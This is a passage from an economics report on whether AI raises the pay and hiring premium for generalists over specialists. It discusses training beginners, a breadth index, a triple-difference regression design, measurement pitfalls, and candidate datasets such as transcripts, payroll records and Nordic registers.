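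Such deliberate design may be uncommon. HEPI reports a survey of 144 employers by the UK's Institute of Student Employers, in which 87% expected AI to reshape graduate and apprentice jobs. In 43% of cases, entry-level roles had already changed without any formal redesign.

Beginners could also learn by checking AI's work. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) outlines a possible career in a call centre, from answering calls to handling difficult cases, evaluating quality, designing AI conversations and finally supervising operations. Nobody has tested whether people learn as much this way. Beginners may also struggle to correct AI in work they have never done, especially if using AI leaves them worse at finding errors. Letting them do some of the work unaided first would probably help.

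In HEPI's article, university leader Mohamed Abdel-Maguid proposes that students work on unfamiliar problems with conflicting evidence throughout their degrees, and explain why they accepted, changed or rejected what AI produced. Yu and Moon suggest compulsory courses in which AI can't meet the learning objectives for the student. Both proposals aim to develop judgement in a subject, which many new schemes neglect. In the creative industries, *Dream machine* (2026) finds that most visible training programmes teach people to use AI but don't replace the apprenticeship in the craft.

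All of this costs money, which juniors' simple work used to bring in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will increasingly have to set aside time for practice done mainly to learn. Singapore's government already refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgement, according to Silicon Continent. Garicano also suggests that competing firms could share the cost of training. Kellogg Insight mentions longer periods of low pay after training, or government loans, but beginners would then pay more for their own training.

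### Which to learn first

Rayo argues for early breadth. Kellogg Insight quotes him as saying that people who learn fundamental principles from several disciplines will be better at directing AI and judging its output. This is plausible, since principles carry over to new problems better than routine procedures do. At BCG, coding experience seemed to help consultants even with statistics. But neither Rayo's argument nor the BCG result shows that a little knowledge of many fields can replace the ability to do one of them well.

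For most beginners, the safest order is probably to build general skills, learn one field well enough to find AI's mistakes without help, and then add a related field. They can still try several subjects before choosing one. Ines could start in audit, spend some time reconciling accounts without AI, and learn databases once she can tell whether the figures make sense. Karl doesn't need to start again, but he would benefit from choosing one of his three fields and looking for a job where someone experienced will check his work.

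Depth gained early may not last without practice. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI had a detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) of 28.4% before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain the fall. Airlines have a similar worry about automation, and the US aviation regulator urges them to let pilots fly manually often enough to keep their skills. A specialist who moves into a second field could keep doing some work in their first field without AI.

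## What data would show whether generalists gain?

A full test would compare the pay and hiring of generalist and specialist graduates, in fields more and less exposed to AI, before and after 2022. Existing studies of generalists each lack part of this. Some measure breadth but not pay, others cover only the years before generative AI, and the best US data on young workers since 2022 don't cover their skills. Researchers have already used most of the necessary methods, but nobody seems to have combined them.

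### An index of breadth

To measure breadth, divide a person's skills into fields and work out each field's share of the total. Then:

breadth = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

Someone whose skills are split equally across four fields scores 1 ÷ (4 × 0.25²), or 4.0. Someone with shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 scores about 1.4. The LinkedIn study of skill diversity used a related formula that gives more weight to small shares, so the second person would score 1.8. Squaring the shares suits this test better, because a few skills picked up in passing shouldn't make a specialist look like a generalist.

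The score depends on how finely the researcher divides the fields. An accountant who does both auditing and tax looks twice as broad if the two count as separate fields, so the researcher should choose the classification before looking at anyone's pay. General skills such as communication need a separate measure. So does depth, because someone with one introductory course in each of three subjects scores 3.0, the same as someone with a degree in each.

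### Transcripts, CVs, work histories and task logs

CVs and online profiles cover skills from any source, including Karl's programming and bookkeeping, but people choose what to list and nobody checks most of it. Work histories are harder to invent, but beginners have very little work history. Task logs, in which a company's software records who did each step of a job and when, measure the breadth of the work an employer assigned, and they don't exist until somebody has been hired.

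Course transcripts are the best source of data on new graduates' breadth. They record subjects, credits and grades before the first job, and students can't rewrite them afterwards. But they would miss much of Karl's breadth, since his degree is in biology and he learned his other two fields elsewhere. They may also overstate what recent students know if AI did some of the coursework.

*Depth or Diversity?* (Seah, Pan and Tan, 2025) uses transcripts to measure how broadly students studied before and after a rule change. In 2007 the National University of Singapore halved the credits that honours students had to take outside their own faculty. The arts and social sciences faculty made students use the freed time for their major, while four other faculties let them choose. The share of courses outside the major fell from about 50% to 45% in arts and social sciences and hardly changed in the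 other four faculties. Students had not expected the new rule, so it changed how broadly they studied for reasons unrelated to their ability.

The economists linked the transcripts to tax records and compared the change in arts graduates' pay with that of graduates from other faculties. Two years after graduation, the more specialised graduating classes earned an estimated 1.9% less than they would have otherwise, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the sixth year the gap was 4.8%, although it was significant only at the 10% level. The specialised graduates changed jobs about as often as the others, so the economists attribute the gap to slower pay growth within firms.

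This is better evidence that breadth raises pay than a comparison of people who chose their own courses. But it comes from one faculty, and the economists could check for a pre-trend using only one earlier pair of classes. The students mostly gave up introductory courses in other faculties and were no less likely to take a second major. The result therefore supports adding some breadth to a major, which is different from splitting time equally between three fields.

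The students entered university between 2005 and 2008, so the study can't show what AI has changed. It does suggest that testing AI's effect will take years. If breadth takes six years to affect pay, the effect on the class of 2023 won't be clear until 2029.

### A regression for a rising premium

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) provides a template. It uses Current Population Survey data from 2018 to June 2026 to test whether the returns to schooling and experience changed in occupations exposed to AI. In the most exposed quarter of occupations, an extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5% more pay before ChatGPT and 6.9% more afterwards. In the least exposed quarter, the figure stayed at 1.7%.

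The survey doesn't record people's skills, so it can't test breadth. But the same method would work with breadth in place of schooling:

log pay = a + b₁ breadth + b₂ exposure + b₃ after + b₄ (breadth × exposure) + b₅ (breadth × after) + b₆ (exposure × after) + b₇ (breadth × exposure × after) + controls + error

For simplicity, breadth is 1 for generalists and 0 for specialists. Exposure is 1 for fields exposed to AI and 0 for others, and "after" is 1 for people who graduated after 2022 and 0 for earlier graduates.

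| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Specialists' log pay in less exposed fields before 2023 |
| b₁ | Generalist premium in less exposed fields before 2023 |
| b₂ | Extra pay of specialists in exposed fields before 2023 |
| b₃ | Change in specialists' pay in less exposed fields |
| b₄ | Difference between the premium in exposed fields and in others before 2023 |
| b₅ | Change in the premium in less exposed fields |
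| b₆ | Extra change in specialists' pay in exposed fields |
| b₇ | Extra change in the premium in exposed fields |
| Controls | Other known differences, such as school grades and region |
| Error | Everything else that affects pay, including luck |

A positive b₇ would show that the premium rose more where AI can do more of the work. The invented premiums below give a b₇ of 4 percentage points.

| Fields | Premium before | Premium after | Change |
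|---|---|---|---|
| Less exposed | +2% | +3% | +1 point |
| Exposed | −4% | +1% | +5 points |

Even after that rise, generalists in exposed fields would earn only 1% more than specialists. b₇ would also exclude any increase that AI caused equally in all fields. That increase would be part of b₅, along with the effects of everything else that has changed since 2022.

If generalists tend to spend longer at university, a fall in the return to schooling in fields exposed to AI could be mistaken for a fall in the return to breadth. The regression should therefore let both returns change in those fields.

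A single before-and-after comparison could also make an older trend look like an effect of AI. Levy Yeyati and colleagues checked for this by estimating the change separately for each year and by testing a false starting date at the beginning of the pandemic. A study of breadth could estimate b₇ separately for each graduating class. If AI is the cause, b₇ should be close to zero for classes before 2023 and then grow as employers use AI more.

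### Comparing graduating classes

Researchers can track experienced workers' pay from before 2022 to after it, but someone who graduated in 2024 has no earlier pay to compare. A test for beginners must therefore compare different graduating classes at the same stage, such as the classes of 2017 to 2019 and 2023 to 2025 one year after graduation. Transcripts would show how broadly each graduate studied.

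Frank and colleagues have come closest to this design. They studied the first jobs of 1.26 million graduates with a similar three-way regression, but they replaced breadth with how much of each person's coursework a language model could handle. In their main version, they counted graduates as "after" if their first job started after ChatGPT's release. This is a problem because a 2022 graduate who started work in 2023 had necessarily searched longer than a classmate who started in summer 2022. When they grouped people by graduating class instead, the three-way result for search time disappeared.

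Their pay figures would also be a poor way to measure whether generalists earn more. A data company estimated them mainly from job title, seniority, employer and location, so two new graduates in the same job would have much the same estimated pay even if one earned more for having broader skills.

A study should measure a graduate's exposure to AI by the jobs that earlier graduates with the same degree took. If it used the graduate's own first job, an accounting graduate who couldn't find accounting work and took a warehouse job would move into the less exposed group. The comparison would then miss graduates who failed to find work in their field, which is one of the outcomes it should measure.

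The classes of 2023 and 2024 chose most of their courses before ChatGPT appeared. Later students may have chosen breadth because of AI, which makes their results harder to interpret.

### What could produce a false result

If able people tend to choose breadth, the premium at any one time will look too large, but b₇ is affected only if the kind of person who chooses breadth changes over time. That could happen if the advice to become a generalist catches on mainly among the strongest students. Pre-university grades would help detect such a change, and studying the effects of an unexpected rule like Singapore's would largely avoid the problem.

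Random errors in measuring breadth make its effect look smaller. If reliability is 0.5, only half the variation in measured breadth is real, and a true effect of 4% appears as about 2%. AI-written CVs could make this worse by listing fields that applicants barely know. If employers still placed a 4% premium on breadth but the reliability of CVs fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the estimated premium would drop from 3.2% to 2%.

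Exposure scores contain errors too. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), a study of British jobs, deals with this by building a separate exposure index from each of nine raters' scores and repeating every estimate with each index. A study of breadth could do the same to check whether b₇ depends on the choice of rater.

These errors also mean the test needs more people. Suppose the standard deviation of graduates' log pay is 0.5, and the sample contains equal numbers of generalists and specialists in each type of field and period. The test would then need about 78,000 graduates to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point rise in the premium. If errors halve the apparent rise, it would need about 310,000.

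Accurate pay records can still mislead because they cover only people who were hired. Suppose half of all generalists could earn $40,000 in a first job and the other half $60,000. If employers hire them all, their average pay is $50,000. If employers start hiring only the second half, average pay among those hired rises to $60,000, but the average across all generalists, counting those without jobs as earning nothing, falls to $30,000. The test therefore needs a separate regression for whether each graduate found work.

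Levy Yeyati and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their results. They found that the return to experience had risen early in people's careers, but this could partly reflect employers becoming more selective about young workers. They also had to correct for a change in how the Census Bureau records the pay of the highest earners. The Bureau hides their exact pay, and in April 2023 it began recording higher values in place of the old cap. The change affected far more people in AI-exposed occupations than in others, so without a correction it could look like an effect of AI.

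### What four hypotheses predict

The table compares generalists with specialists since 2022. "Breadth made cheap" means that AI lets specialists do work in other fields, so employers have less reason to pay for people who already know several fields.

| Hypothesis | Average pay | Spread of pay | Hiring | Job breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising premium | Generalists gain, especially in exposed fields | No clear prediction | Generalists' chances improve | Probably increases |
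| Insurance only | Generalists gain nothing on average | Generalists have fewer large losses | Generalists find other work sooner if their main field shrinks | Need not change |
| Breadth made cheap | Any generalist premium shrinks | Differences between the groups shrink | Any generalist advantage shrinks | May increase |
| No change | Same gap as before | Same gap as before | Same gap as before | No extra change in exposed fields |

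Jobs could become broader either because employers will pay more for generalists or because AI has made it easier for anyone to do varied work. So even if job adverts start to list more kinds of task, they can't show on their own whether generalists gain. Only data on pay and hiring can distinguish between these explanations.

Gains and losses can cancel out in average pay, so a test of the insurance hypothesis would have to compare how many generalists and specialists suffer large losses.

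Hiring may be the most informative column for beginners, since their employment has changed much more than their base pay.

### Which existing data could run the test

ADP's payroll records have nearly all the pay and hiring data needed, but they don't measure a worker's breadth. They also don't include individual education, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to use the share of graduates in each occupation. Someone missing from the records may be unemployed or working for a company outside the sample. To show whether generalists gain, ADP would have to link its records to transcripts and to data on people without jobs.

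*College and Beyond II*, a collection of student records from the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research, covers more than a million students at 19 US public colleges. Ithaka S+R's *Measuring the Economic Value of a Liberal Education* (2025) uses it to measure the breadth of individual students' courses. The collection is large enough for the test, but it covers enrolments only from 2000 to 2021, and the alumni survey that the data archive ICPSR distributes with it also dates from 2021. Researchers would need to add newer cohorts of students and link them to earnings records.

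US longitudinal surveys, which follow the same people for years, are too old or too new to show whether generalists gain. One main cohort was born between 1980 and 1984, according to PolicyRisk's *Tracking Gen Y Careers?* (2025). The Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to start interviewing about 17,000 young people in autumn 2027, but they will mostly finish university in the 2030s. There are also too few of them to detect a small change in the premium.

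Cuts to federal education surveys have made this question harder to answer. Pell Institute's *NCES One Year Later* reports that most of the cancelled sample surveys have not returned, although the government has issued a contract for a 2028 study of graduates' later lives. IHEP's *Without BPS we lose the long view of students’ experiences* (2026) says that a contract to follow students from their first year into work was still cancelled in April.

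Nordic registers are the most promising source. They can link education, employers and earnings for nearly the whole population, including people without jobs. Economists already use them to study AI and young workers. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) covers all private-sector employment in Norway, with a public comparison updated every month. But a register that records only a person's degree and main subject can't show how broad their courses were, so researchers would have to add university transcripts.

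A Nordic result might not apply to the United States. Hernæs and Kostøl estimate almost no relative decline for young Norwegians in the occupations most exposed to AI, though the estimate is imprecise. *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (2026) repeats the main US payroll analyses with Finnish data and finds no systematic loss of young people's jobs linked to AI. If AI has changed Nordic labour markets less than the US one, it may also have changed the return to being a generalist less.

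Lightcast's job adverts are better for measuring job breadth. Wang and colleagues matched each task in their sample of adverts to a group of specialised or common skills. Applying the breadth index to the specialised groups would show whether employers now combine more fields in one job. But adverts don't show who got the job, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them. Lightcast also sells collections of online career profiles, but these share the main weakness of LinkedIn's, which is that people decide what to include.

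Researchers could test hiring without waiting for other data by sending employers pairs of invented applications with equally good grades, one from a specialist and one from a generalist. They would then count the interview invitations each type received. Repeating the experiment every year would show whether employers' preferences were changing. It could show what had changed since 2022 only if somebody had run a similar experiment before then.

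### The missing measure of hand-off costs

None of these sources would explain why jobs became broader or narrower. In Demirer and colleagues' model, job breadth depends partly on the cost of passing work between people, which national statistics don't record. O*NET lists an occupation's tasks but not their order, so Demirer and colleagues used business processes that practitioners had documented step by step, and had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. They checked the language model's ordering against event logs, which record steps as people carry them out.

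Event logs could also help measure hand-offs. Suppose one insurance clerk finishes part of a claim at 10:00. A colleague opens it at 14:00, reads for 20 minutes before changing anything, and then sends it back with a question. The four-hour wait costs little in wages if both people had other work to do. The extra work created by the hand-off is the reading and the question, plus any conversation the software didn't record.

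A company could combine its logs with short diaries in which employees note the time they spend explaining work or correcting misunderstandings. If it did this before and after introducing AI, it could see whether hand-offs took less time afterwards. It would also need to record which skills each task requires, because AI can make a broad job easier by simplifying some of its tasks, even if hand-offs take as long as before.
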